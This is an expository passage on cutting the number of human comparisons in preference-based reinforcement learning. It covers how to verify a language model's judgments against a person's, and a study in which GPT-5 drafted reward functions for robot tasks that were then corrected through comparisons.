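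A person who wants to rely on a model's comparisons should check some of them. If the model agrees with the person on about 90% of pairs, measuring that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 139 checks, or 23 minutes at 10 seconds each. Checking is worthwhile if the model then replaces 5,000 human comparisons, which would take almost 14 hours. For a task like the 2012 mountain car, where fifteen answers were enough, checking the model would take longer than answering the questions.

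Even 90% agreement may not be good enough. Random errors at a 10% rate reduced MRN's success on the button task to 16%, and a model's errors are unlikely to be random. If a model consistently misjudges one kind of movement, it will repeat the mistake when asked more questions, and a random check may include few pairs with that kind of movement.

Language models can also reduce the number of answers needed from people by writing a first version of the reward. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the environment's source code and a short description of each task, collected five candidate rewards and kept the one that worked best. A person had to turn the model's output into a working program. The learner then used comparisons to correct the chosen reward.

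On Walker-walk, the corrections were essential. GPT-5's reward used the right quantities (speed, posture and height) but added them together, so a robot standing still at the right height received half of the maximum reward. The official reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so a motionless robot receives only a sixth of the maximum. The learner therefore first needed comparisons to undo part of GPT-5's reward. On the Meta-World tasks, GPT-5's rewards were the best of the three starting points.

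With a GPT-5 reward, the arm still pressed the button in at least 85% of attempts when the learner received about 500 comparisons instead of the usual 5,000. PEBBLE fell below 60%. At 10 seconds per answer, a person would spend about 83 minutes on the 500 comparisons. But a program supplied all the comparisons in this test, so the saving for people could be smaller.
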